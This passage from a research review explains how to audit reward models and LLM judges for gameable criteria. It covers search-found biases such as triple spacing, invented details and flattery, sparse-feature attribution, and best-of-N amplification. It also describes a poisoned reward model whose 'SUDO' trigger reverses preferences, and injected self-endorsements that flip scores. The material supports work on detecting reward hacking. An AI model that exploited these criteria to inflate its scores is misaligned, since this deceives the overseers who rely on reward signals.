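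"Hope this helps!" is a better example of a gameable criterion than most of the confirmed biases. It is three words long, adds nothing to the answer, and raised the reward with every rewriter. It failed the final test because the judge showed no preference for or against it, and the test follows the strict definition of reward hacking, which counts only attributes that make a response worse. An auditor who uses the broad definition should also look at attributes with a judge win rate near 0.5.

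Wang and colleagues found triple spacing the most surprising result. The record of the search shows how it got there:

| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

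One sampled answer happened to contain a typo, which gave the LLM the idea of typing errors. Typing errors and doubled words both lowered the reward, but the search kept the idea because the judge almost never chose them. A later variation, triple spaces, raised the reward. A search that kept only attributes with positive rewards would have dropped the idea immediately. None of the sampled answers on this topic had triple spaces, so no attribution computed on those answers could have revealed the preference for them.

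The effect of triple spacing also depends heavily on the topic. It ranges from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, and is positive on 13 topics and negative on 7. The average is only +0.07, so a global measurement would suggest that triple spacing has almost no effect on the reward. A policy could still increase its reward by using triple spaces only on the topics where they help. Wang and colleagues caution that it may never learn to do so, because training can reinforce only what the policy produces, and a policy seldom or never produces triple-spaced text.

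A user asked whether a newspaper had corrected a story, and the original answer admitted ignorance. One rewrite added a quoted denial from an invented editor-in-chief. The researchers suspected that the reward model favoured invented details in general, so they wrote that attribute by hand and tested it. Plausible false details about made-up events raised the reward by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred them in only 15.6% of pairs. An attribute found by search can therefore be a special case of a wider fault, which someone has to read the examples to notice.

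The opposite danger is generalising too far from one topic. Turning an answer into a list raised the reward by 2.30 points on how-to questions but changed it by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts. A list of steps suits a how-to guide, so the preference may be justified there. This comparison came from a preliminary check that did not use the judge, and it shows only that the reward model's preference for lists depends on the topic.

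### Training a model to make better guesses

The LLM that proposes candidates in this search never improves. RewardExplainer, a small language model from He and colleagues, is designed to learn from the rewriting tests. It reads a prompt and two responses and describes what the reward model may have rewarded in the higher-scoring response, for example "Restates the original equation before solving it."

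Training has two stages. The explainer first learns to imitate descriptions written by GPT-4o. It then writes several descriptions for each pair of responses, and an LLM runs the two-way test on each one, adding and removing the behaviour. A description passes if the score moves as expected both times. The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, to make the descriptions that passed more probable and those that failed less probable.

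For the reward model FsfairX and a 4-billion-parameter explainer, the second stage raised the share of descriptions that passed in both directions from 32.3% to 48.4%, well above the rate for GPT-4o's descriptions. Across three reward models and three explainers, the fully trained versions had pass rates between 38% and 48%, so most descriptions still failed in at least one direction. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, about 25% would pass.

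Scores were much higher on another measure, the share of cases in which a description correctly predicted the reward model's choice, which rose from 73.6% to 91.6%. But a description can predict the choice without identifying its cause. If the winning response is both longer and friendlier, "longer" predicts the choice even when the reward model responds only to friendliness. The two-way test is therefore the better guide for an auditor.

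A behaviour that passes the test affects the score, but it may be a legitimate sign of quality. For example, when a user asked why cattle can fly, opening the weaker answer with a plain statement that they can't raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, as it should. To find faults, He and colleagues collected descriptions for 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, kept those that passed the rewriting test, and had an LLM pick out the ones unrelated to quality. The result was six habits: wordy repetition, polished vocabulary, restating the user's situation, drifting into neighbouring topics, assertive wording, and precise-looking statements of uncertainty, such as claiming "roughly 80–90% confidence" without any basis.

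They then used such descriptions to correct the reward models. For each training comparison, GPT-4o added one of the unwanted habits to the rejected response and left the preferred response unchanged. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model that the habit doesn't make up for a worse answer. A control version of each model received the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives the scores on two tests of resistance to superficial cues, RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench. JudgeBiasBench comes from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) and covers 12 types of bias.

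| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

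Targeted data did better than ordinary data every time, but ordinary data alone produced about 60% to 70% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. The main evidence for targeting comes from JudgeBiasBench, where it added four to five points beyond ordinary data for the two weaker models. Skywork, the strongest of the three at the start, gained about one point or less on each test. On JudgeBench, a general test of choosing the better answer, scores rose or fell by less than two points.

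### Measuring what a search misses

The search found biases on 7 topics, but it may have missed biases that Skywork-V2-8B has on the other 13. To estimate how much the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases. They added a bonus to the reward whenever a response opened with a word like "Sure", contained section headings, or contained a list. They also added random noise, to represent everything else that affects a score, and checked whether the LLM in step 2 named the planted attribute.

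The LLM often named the attribute that earned the bonus, even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. With so much noise, the scores carry little information about the attribute, so Wang and colleagues infer that the LLM doesn't strictly limit itself to attributes that separate high scores from low ones. It may have named headings and lists because they are easy to see, in which case it would do worse with an attribute that is harder to notice.

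The success rate also depended on how common the attribute was in the sampled answers, and was highest when a good share of them had it and a good share lacked it. If every answer opens with "Sure", there are no answers without it for comparison, and if none does, nothing in the answers would lead the LLM to propose it. The figures are rough because each condition had only ten runs. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of 72%.

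Mutation can find attributes that no sample contains, as it did with triple spacing. When the researchers compared searches with one, three and five rounds, each trying 320 attributes in total, the five-round search appeared to work best. They ran each version only once and regard the comparison as tentative.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has an LLM write each candidate pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Running these programs on thousands of examples makes rare patterns easier to measure. The method keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data, then edits them out of texts to see whether a classifier's prediction changes. For classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, the edits confirmed an effect for nine of ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, a related model. One pattern that strongly predicted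 a label in the data had no confirmed effect on either model.

*UNMASK* also used a collection of online comments in which earlier researchers had marked mentions of eight identity groups, which classifiers tend to associate with toxic language. These marks provided a partial list of criteria to find. *UNMASK* rediscovered six of the groups without seeing the marks, but missed "male" and "female". A simple list of the ten words most associated with toxicity contained only insults and none of the groups. However, programs can't easily express criteria such as a flattering tone or a weak argument.

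Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first part of their method to RewardBench 2 and found that length, headings and apologetic refusals predicted which responses counted as better. They examined only the data, not a reward model, so these patterns, like the weights fitted to the French votes, show what a reward model could learn but not whether any particular model has learned it.

Exhaustive search avoids the problem of recall, but only for very short responses. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the model) as the answer. The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer, and the models tended to overvalue common tokens. They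 also gave low scores to the names of some identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful content. One model scored "pathologist" at −9.25, next to "killers" at −9.31.

The advantage of testing every single-token response is that it finds ones nobody would have thought to test, such as "pathologist". But even the smaller vocabulary allows more than 16 billion two-token responses, so Christian and colleagues had to use a non-exhaustive search for longer answers. Testing single tokens also can't reveal a preference for length, lists or flattery.

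### When the judge shares the bias

An attribute reaches the final list of Wang and colleagues only if the judge prefers responses without it. Suppose that flattery adds one point to the reward, and that people choose the flattering version in 40% of pairs but the judge chooses it in 60%. The search would treat flattery as an improvement and may discard it in an early round. This example is realistic because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges preferred excessive agreement with the user far more often than people did.

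Reward models and judges share some biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, flattery of the user's views, and overconfidence. Both kinds of scorer favour longer responses (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026). The search by Wang and colleagues would probably miss length for a second reason, because they tell the rewriters to keep the length about the same and discourage candidates that require large changes.

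Wang and colleagues' test with planted biases can't reveal this weakness. The judge in that test was a copy of the reward model with the bonus subtracted instead of added, so the two were bound to disagree about the planted attribute. They also argue that the choice of judge shouldn't matter much, because readers can see that the reported biases are undesirable. That is true of triple spacing, but the argument doesn't apply to attributes that the judge's votes removed.

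Using several judges isn't a full solution. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) explains that combining judges or reversing the order of the answers reduces their individual errors but not the biases they share. When LLM judges rated how wordy some responses were, their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. A panel of such judges would agree with one another and still differ from people. *CARE* (2026) adds that biases can compound when many LLM scores are combined. Related models may also have inherited the same habits from shared training (*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, 2026), so agreement between them is weak confirmation.

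Questions with known answers can reveal a judge's mistakes without relying on a second model's preferences. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses them to search for biases in LLM judges. A larger "teacher" model rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to display a known bias, and the judge under audit picks an answer and explains its choice. When the judge picks the wrong answer, it has to explain its reasoning further, and the teacher uses that explanation to name possible new biases. To test a new bias, the teacher adds it to the wrong answers in JudgeBench, which has objective labels. The search accepts the bias if the judge then makes more errors.

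The search accepted between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven judges, and these raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. However, the search accepts a bias if it increases the error rate by any amount. For a judge that mostly guesses, a meaningless rewrite would do that about half the time by chance. The judge with 48 accepted biases had an error rate of 48.6% before any rewriting, so some of the 48 are probably due to chance. The average increase is probably also too high, because the same pairs were used to select the biases and to measure them.

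Length may also explain part of the effect. In a separate check on two judges, rewriting the wrong answers raised the error rate by about 21 points. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to their original length, only 2.2 points of the increase remained. They conclude that length isn't the whole explanation. The check can't show how much of the effect is due to length, because cutting an answer short can also remove the added bias or leave the answer visibly incomplete.

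Known answers exist for mathematics, code and factual questions, but not for requests for comfort or for opinions on ethical dilemmas, where flattery is more likely to matter. For such prompts, an auditor can have people vote on the rewritten pairs for the candidates that raise the reward most, including those that the judge rates highly. With 100 pairs per candidate and three people per pair, as Bharadwaj and colleagues used, checking 20 candidates would take 6,000 votes.

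## Attribution to features inside the reward model

An LLM that searches for biases gets most of its ideas from the responses it reads. An auditor with access to the weights can also look for biases in the reward model's internal state, because the model can't give extra points for a property unless that state represents it in some form.

### The score as a sum

In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token. The reward head reads only the list for the final token, after the last layer. If $h$ is this list, $w$ holds the head's weights and $c$ is a constant, the score is

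$$r = w^\top h + c = \sum_j w_j h_j + c.$$

The score is linear in the entries $h_j$ of the final state, so the usual attribution methods agree on how much each entry contributes. These contributions are of little use on their own. The final state of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, has 4,096 entries, and a single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person could name.

The auditor can also divide the state in other ways. If $h = u + v$, the score is $w^\top u + w^\top v + c$, so any way of writing the state as a sum also divides the score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, divides the state by which part of the network produced it. Each of the Skywork model's 32 layers has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The outputs of these 64 components and the initial embedding of the token add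 up to the final state. This division shows which parts of the network contributed to the score, but not which properties of the response led to those contributions.

A sparse autoencoder divides the state by content instead. Researchers train this small network to rebuild the state from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. It writes the state as

$$h = d_0 + \sum_i f_i d_i + e,$$

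where $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, $f_i$ is its activation (zero for most directions), $d_0$ is a constant and $e$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Multiplying by the reward head's weights gives

$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i) + (w^\top d_0 + c) + w^\top e.$$

Each feature therefore has a fixed weight, $w^\top d_i$, the number of points it adds to the score per unit of activation. An auditor can calculate these weights once, without running the model on any text. When she compares two responses, the constants cancel. The difference in score is then each feature's difference in activation times its weight, summed over all features, plus the difference between the two errors.

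### Three features by hand

Suppose a reward model's final state has only two numbers, its reward head has weights $w = (2, 1)$, and its constants are zero. An auditor has labelled an autoencoder's three directions "direct answer", "compliment" and "hedging". For one response, the state is $(1.2, 0.9)$ and the score is 3.3.

| Feature | Direction | Points per unit | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
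| Direct answer | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.5 | +3.0 |
| Compliment | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Hedging | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rebuilt state | (1.1, 0.8) | | | 3.0 |
| Error | (0.1, 0.1) | | | +0.3 |

The contributions and the error add up to 3.3 exactly. The error's effect on the score depends on its direction as well as its size. An error of $(0.1, -0.2)$ would be larger but would leave the score unchanged, since $2 \times 0.1 - 0.2 = 0$. If an autoencoder is trained to minimise only the squared error in the state, the first error has a lower loss (0.02) than the second (0.05), even though the first shifts the score. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds the squared error in the score to the training loss. With equal weight on both terms, the first error's loss rises to 0.11 and the second's stays at 0.05, so the error that preserves the score now has the lower loss.

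The total is exact once the error is included, but it can be divided among the features in more than one way. A dictionary has more directions than the state has numbers, so different combinations of features can describe the same state. Here, an activation of 1.1 for "direct answer" and 0.8 for "compliment" also gives the rebuilt state $(1.1, 0.8)$. The total is again 3.0, but the compliment now receives 0.8 points instead of 0.5, and hedging receives nothing. Two autoencoders trained on the same reward model could differ in this way.

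The sum also doesn't show what would happen if the policy left out the compliment. The model would then read a different text, and every activation could change. If the compliment had made the rest of the response sound less hesitant, removing it might raise the activation of "hedging" from 0.5 to 0.7, and the score would fall by 0.7 points rather than 0.5. A neural network still computes the final state from the text, so all the difficulties of attribution in neural scorers remain. The three labels are also the auditor's interpretation, and the arithmetic would be the same if the second feature responded to exclamation marks.

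### A reward model built from sparse features

Making the reward model calculate its score from the features removes the reconstruction error. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama 3 models, using 50 million text sequences. They then discarded the later layers and attached a new reward head directly to the sparse features. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active for a response. They kept the encoder fixed and trained the earlier layers and the new head on about 80,000 human preference comparisons.

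This model's score is exactly $\sum_i w_i f_i$, so the information that the autoencoder loses can no longer affect it. The change didn't make the model less accurate. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork reward model of similar origin, and it has only 4.3 billion parameters because half of the layers were removed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the model's benchmark score fell to 68.4, so the accuracy depends partly on what the autoencoder learned.

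GPT-4o labeled each feature from the texts that activated it. Feature 58353, "calculations and programming", and feature 60427, "ethical considerations", have positive weights, while feature 17289, "harmful actions and advice", has a negative one. The printed texts that activate feature 60427 include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The label suggests that the model rewards ethical care, but it may partly reward a stock closing line, which any policy could add. Adding that line to other responses and rescoring them would show which explanation is right.

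Zhang and colleagues tested their control over the model by multiplying the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses. The scores of safe answers to dangerous requests rose, and the scores of other responses hardly changed. By the formula, changing a weight affects only the scores of responses in which the feature is active, so the experiment confirms that this feature is active mainly in safe answers. It can't show whether the feature represents safety or the usual wording of a refusal.

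Training could also make the features harder to interpret. The encoder is fixed, but training changes the layers that feed it to make the features more useful for predicting preferences. Nothing in the training loss keeps each feature tied to a single idea.

### From features to candidate criteria

Most researchers have applied autoencoders to already trained reward models, often in the middle layers, where features may be easier to interpret. The reward is no longer an exact sum of feature contributions there, because later layers process the features before they reach the reward head. Researchers have to estimate a feature's effect from gradients, or measure it by removing the feature and rerunning the later layers.

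An early experiment in 2024 studied a reward model built on GPT-J, an older open language model. The researchers trained autoencoders on six of its layers, with about 32,000 features in each. They used gradients to pick the 300 most promising features, then removed these one at a time and recorded the change in score. Some features pointed to crude criteria. The reward model penalised web addresses and repeated text, and it rewarded polite exchanges and admissions that the user was right. The researchers then tested these ideas by editing text. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, which makes the phrase a plausible gameable criterion for that model.

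Removing the relevant features usually accounted for only part of the score change an edit produced. The search also covered only 2,000 of about 155,000 comparisons, those where the reward model scored the two responses most differently. The reward model was weak by current standards, so its quirks may not be typical of newer models.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for features related to safety in reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which they had trained on about 102,000 comparisons. For each feature, they added up its activation over all the preferred responses ($A^+$) and all the rejected ones ($A^-$), and calculated

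$$s = \frac{A^+ - A^-}{A^+ + A^- + C},$$

where $C$ is the average of $A^+ + A^-$ over all features. If $C$ is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.40. A rare feature with totals of 3 and 1 has the same ratio but scores only 0.02, so the constant prevents rare features from dominating the ranking.

This score measures how strongly a feature is associated with the human labels. It doesn't use the reward head, so a high value doesn't show that the feature raises the reward. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 with the highest ratings. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating to more than 80%, and their ratings never differed by more than two points on the five-point scale. But this filtering deliberately removes features that separate preferred from rejected responses without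 being about safety, which are the ones an auditor looking for gameable criteria would want to see.

One test of the 32 features used them to choose which training comparisons to corrupt. Reversing the labels of the 5% of comparisons with the strongest safety signal, then retraining, lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety questions from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary conversation stayed at about 90%. Reversing a random 5% had almost no effect on safety accuracy. The features therefore identify the comparisons from which the model learns about safety. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the weakest signal improved safety accuracy by less than two points in both models.

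### Flagging features from examples of hacking

Beigi and colleagues start with a trained policy and assume that the auditor can't see the reward model, only responses from the policy and from the model before training. They train a new network to assign high scores to the trained policy's responses. In each step, the network scores one response from the trained policy and four from the earlier model, and has to identify the trained policy's response. If it scores that response 2 and the others 0, it gives the correct choice a probability of 65%, and training raises this probability.

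The paper tests the method on policies trained with five known reward models. The reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones, although the paper's introduction claims a minimum of 0.89. The autoencoder then divides the reconstructed score among its features, not the original score, so the result has the same weakness as a surrogate model. Training can also change a policy's style in ways that the reward model never rewarded, and the reconstruction wrongly gives points for any such change that helps identify the trained policy.

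To flag suspicious features, the auditor collects responses that scored highly but that she knows to be bad. For each feature, she calculates the average contribution to these responses, $\bar H_i$, and compares it with the feature's mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over ordinary data. She flags the feature if

$$\bar H_i > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} > 2.$$

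Suppose a feature for restating the question contributes 0.9 points on average to the bad responses, against a usual mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. That is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the rule flags it. A feature for answering the question contributes 1.5 points to the same responses, but its usual mean is 1.3 and its standard deviation is 0.4, so it is 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. A ranking by contribution would put the second feature first, but the rule doesn't flag it because good responses have it too.

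On responses encouraged by a reward model that favored length, the rule flagged 22 features, which GPT-4o described as wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For a policy that refused harmless requests, it flagged 19 features related to refusals, hedging and safety phrases. Beigi and colleagues added up each response's points from the flagged features. In the length case, this sum ranked a hacked response above an ordinary one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple heuristic for that kind of hacking. For refusals, the figures were 86% and 63%.

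The rule finds features that are unusually strong in the bad examples, but those features may not be what makes the examples bad. If most of the bad examples were about cooking, a cooking feature with a positive weight could satisfy the rule. The auditor also needs 100 to 500 examples, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them requires some idea of what hacking looks like. The method is therefore better suited to breaking a known problem into more specific behaviors, such as restatement and caveats, than to finding a problem that nobody has noticed.

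### Endorsements, paraphrases and a backdoor

*Preference instability* is the name that *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives to a reversal of a reward model's preference by an edit that should not matter. The study made three kinds of edit to pairs in which the reward model had originally preferred the better response:

- **Paraphrase.** GPT-4o rewords the parts of both responses to which the score is most sensitive, repeatedly, until the preference reverses.
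- **Injection.** The better response gets a warning that it may be harmful or misleading, and the worse one gets a statement that it is helpful and safe.
- **Trigger.** The word "SUDO" appears at the end of the prompt. This works on one of the four models, which other researchers had trained with 10% poisoned examples so that the word would reverse its preferences.

The injected endorsement very nearly fits the definition of a gameable criterion, because it takes only a few words and doesn't make a wrong date right. Only the endorsement would be useful to a policy, but the study changes both responses at once, so a reversal doesn't show whether the endorsement raised one score or the warning lowered the other.

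The researchers then trained small classifiers to recognise the edited pairs from the reward model's activations at layer 12. One version used the raw activations and the other used sparse features, both averaged over the words of each response. The table shows their accuracy on pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

| Reward model | Edit | Raw state | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 8 billion parameters | Paraphrase | 50.9% | 94.6% |
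| Skywork-V2, 8 billion parameters | Injection | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Poisoned model, 7 billion parameters | Paraphrase | 51.4% | 92.7% |
| Poisoned model, 7 billion parameters | Injection | 73.6% | 98.2% |
| Poisoned model, 7 billion parameters | Trigger | 54.3% | 92.7% |

The difference is large, but part of it may come from the order of averaging rather than from the features being meaningful. The autoencoder processes each word's state before averaging, while the raw version averages first. A strong signal on a single word can disappear in the average of a long response, so any method that picks it out beforehand would have an advantage. On a second dataset of short factual answers, the raw version was already 97% to 98% accurate at recognising injections.

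The researchers scored each token by how strongly it activated the affected features, to show where the model had responded to the edits. In their examples from the poisoned model, the highest-scoring tokens were in the injected phrases or the trigger, while high scores were more scattered in paraphrases. Suppressing the features associated with the trigger restored the correct preference in about 95% of the triggered pairs, so those features helped cause the reversal.

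As a test of discovery, though, this favours the method, because the researchers had to know the trigger before they could find the features by comparing texts with and without the edit. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would need another reason to include "SUDO" in her texts, and the related features might never become active. The maps also show where a feature is active rather than how many points it adds, since layer 12 is far from the reward head.

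### High contributions and small effects

Nadaf examined whether a component's contribution to the score predicts how much the score changes when a researcher alters the component's output. In activation patching, the standard method for this, the researcher replaces one component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected response, runs the remaining layers, and records the change in score.

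The last layers contribute the most to the score. In both reward models tested, Skywork and ArmoRM, the final feed-forward component was among the top ten contributors for at least 192 of the 200 comparisons in each category. Patching ranked the components differently. The table shows the rank correlation between the size of a component's contribution and the size of its patching effect, across all 64 components.

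| Comparison | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Components with high contributions were no more likely than others to have a large effect when patched, and for Skywork they were somewhat less likely to. In the helpfulness comparison, the largest contributions came from layers 31, 30 and 29 (counting from 0), but the largest patching effects came from layers 0 and 1. Patching all the components for one pair of responses took about half an hour, so each figure comes from a single pair, and the exact values may not hold for others.

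A component's contribution to the score and its patching effect measure different things. The first layers process the words themselves, and everything later depends on them, so replacing their output is a little like replacing the text, and the score changes as expected. Nadaf explains the weak patching effects of the late components by redundancy, with parallel paths making up for a missing one. That can't explain the weak effect of the last feed-forward component, because no later layer can make up for it. Apart from a rescaling of the whole state before the head, swapping its output should change the score by the difference between its contributions to the two responses. Its contribution was 5.60 points, but its patching effect was close to zero. It may contribute about the same amount to both responses, in which case it explains the level of the score and not the preference. An auditor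 should therefore compare contributions between responses.

The result doesn't directly discredit sparse features in the final state. Changing one such feature's activation by a unit changes the score by the feature's weight, again apart from the rescaling. Nadaf proposes decomposing the final state into these features but has not done it. The match between weight and score change would also be true by construction, and an auditor couldn't use it to find which edit to the text changes the activation.

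### Testing the labels

A direction's label can be wrong even when the direction affects the score. Nadaf derived six directions, including "agreement", "confidence" and "hedging", from pairs of contrasting texts. In the Skywork model, all six pointed partly the same way as the reward head's weights, and adding any of them to the model's state raised the score. It is odd that confidence and hedging both raised it, and by nearly the same amount (0.77 and 0.71 points per unit). The directions may share a component that none of the labels describes.

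The six effects on the score don't add much evidence either. Each is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the direction's alignment with the reward head, as the linear formula predicts for adding a direction of fixed length just before the head. The model rewarded the agreement direction most strongly, although it heavily penalised flattering responses in a test with edited text. That test used only two pairs, so neither result is secure, but an auditor who had seen only the directions would have reported a bias that the edited texts contradict.

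The top feature that Shi and colleagues found, feature 1472, has a similar problem. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material. Yet its score is +0.59, which by their formula means that it is more active in the preferred, safer responses, the opposite of what the label suggests. The feature probably responds to any discussion of such material, including a refusal that names the problem.

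ArmoRM's features do not need to be labeled afterwards, because its network gives each response 19 separate scores with names such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity. It then combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. One informal analysis measured how often each scoring head gave the higher score to the response that people preferred. On 800 comparisons from Anthropic's preference data, only the readability head reached 65%. The safety head favored the preferred response 52.0% of the time and the helpfulness head 42.9%. On RewardBench, whose comparisons mostly isolate one ability, 17 heads reached 65%. On HelpSteer2, a collection of responses with separate ratings for several qualities, 18 did.

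A head can measure the property it is named for without predicting overall preference. The verbosity head matched people's choices in 39.0% of the Anthropic comparisons, but a perfect measure of verbosity would do the same if people chose the less wordy response in the other 61%. On HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in their verbosity ratings, the head agreed with the ratings 95.0% of the time. A fair test of a head's label therefore needs texts that differ in the named property and little else, as in a rewriting experiment.

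A correctly labelled head may also respond to other attributes. On 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head was right 67.0% of the time and the safety head 71.0%. The gap is only eight pairs and could be chance, but the safety head clearly responds to more than safety, so a policy's safety score may rise without its responses becoming any safer.

### Bias directions in LLM judges

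An LLM judge that writes its grade as text has no reward head, so its grade doesn't divide into a sum in the same way. *Inside the Unfair Judge* looks for directions in the judge's internal states that go with unfair grades. The study takes answers to 4,500 questions and adds cues, such as "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of the answer or a note that most reviewers liked or disliked it. It keeps the cases in which the judge's grade, from 1 to 10, shifts clearly as expected. For each kind of bias, it then summarises how the judge's internal states differ with and without the cue across these cases, which gives a direction for that bias.

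To test whether the directions affect grades, the researchers added them to the internal state of three open judges with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Adding a direction to the state for an unedited answer reproduced the biased grade, and subtracting it for an edited answer restored the original one. Random directions of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. This is a weak control because a random direction in a state of 4,096 numbers typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any given direction, so it barely overlaps with the directions the model uses. In a stricter control, the researchers swapped directions between biases to rule out the possibility that they all simply mean "low grade". They claim only that the directions are sufficient to change grades, not that the judge normally uses them.

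The directions also helped predict errors on three benchmarks held out of the training data. Between an answer whose grade the cue had lowered and one whose grade had stayed fair, a simple linear predictor picked out the lowered grade 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a predictor that used only the text. An auditor could use such a predictor to decide which grades to check.

Undeserved high grades matter more for gaming than undeserved low ones, because a policy benefits from the high ones. However, the prediction test is about undeserved low grades, and the judges reacted more strongly to negative cues than to positive ones. A policy can add a positive cue, such as "this response has been carefully revised", but it gains nothing from a negative one, such as describing itself as GPT-2.

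### Internal features and black-box search

Two results suggest that looking inside a reward model does not find gameable criteria that an auditor would otherwise miss. One attempt to find undesirable features this way was less fruitful than black-box search, which uses only responses and scores. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment with planted rules, internal features did not reliably help either.

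Part of the reason may be that the two approaches share a bottleneck. A person or an LLM has to label each feature by reading the texts that activate it, which is much like guessing a criterion by reading high-scoring responses. An autoencoder also gives the auditor tens of thousands of features to read, most of them unrelated to gaming. And a feature stays inactive if what it detects never occurs in her texts, so she would probably have missed the preference for triple spaces.

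Internal features may be more useful for explaining a particular unexpected score. If one response scores two points higher than another for no obvious reason, the auditor can list the features whose contributions differ most, guess the cause, and test that guess by editing the text. The 2024 experiment shows that such guesses can hold up when tested, at least for a weak reward model. The same list can also reveal faults in the edit. For example, someone who shortens a response may accidentally remove its final punctuation, and a change in a punctuation feature would show that the two versions differ in more than length.

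## What happens when the score is optimised or corrected

An audit measures what a scorer rewards in the responses the auditor has. Once a policy trains on the score, or a developer keeps only the highest-scoring responses, the mix of responses changes, and a property that was rare or harmless in the audit can become common. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call this a gap between measurement and optimisation. The same gap affects repairs to a scorer, because developers usually check a correction on the kind of data that revealed the fault.

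### Selection changes which criteria matter

Suppose that 10% of a policy's answers contain an invented statistic. The reward model gives 7 to half of these answers, 3 to the other half, and 5 to every answer without an invented statistic. Answers with and without invented statistics both average 5, so invented statistics have no correlation with the score, and an auditor who compared the averages would find no difference.

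Best-of-N picks an answer with an invented statistic whenever at least one of the N answers scores 7. Each answer has a 5% chance of doing so, which makes the probability $1-0.95^N$ for any N above a handful:

| Answers sampled | Chance that the selected answer contains an invented statistic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 64 | 96% |

Training has a similar effect. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it, the policy that best satisfies the training objective gives a response $y$ to the prompt $x$ the probability

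$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The share of answers with invented statistics rises from 10% to 29% with $\beta=1$, and to 75% with $\beta=0.5$. The exponential raises the weight of answers that score 7 by much more than it lowers the weight of those that score 3. Every answer that scored 7 had an invented statistic, so an auditor could have found this criterion in the original answers by looking at the highest scores instead of the averages.

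A rewarded oddity such as triple spacing can also remain rare after optimisation, because the formula multiplies the probability that a response already has. Suppose that one answer in a billion has triple spaces and that this adds 1.2 points to the score. With a weak penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the formula multiplies the probability of such answers by about 163,000, but they would still make up only 0.016% of the total.

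An audit of existing responses can therefore flag criteria that a policy won't exploit and miss ones that it will. To predict which criteria the policy will exploit, the auditor needs to know what it writes as well as what the scorer rewards.

### Evidence that policies exploit scorers

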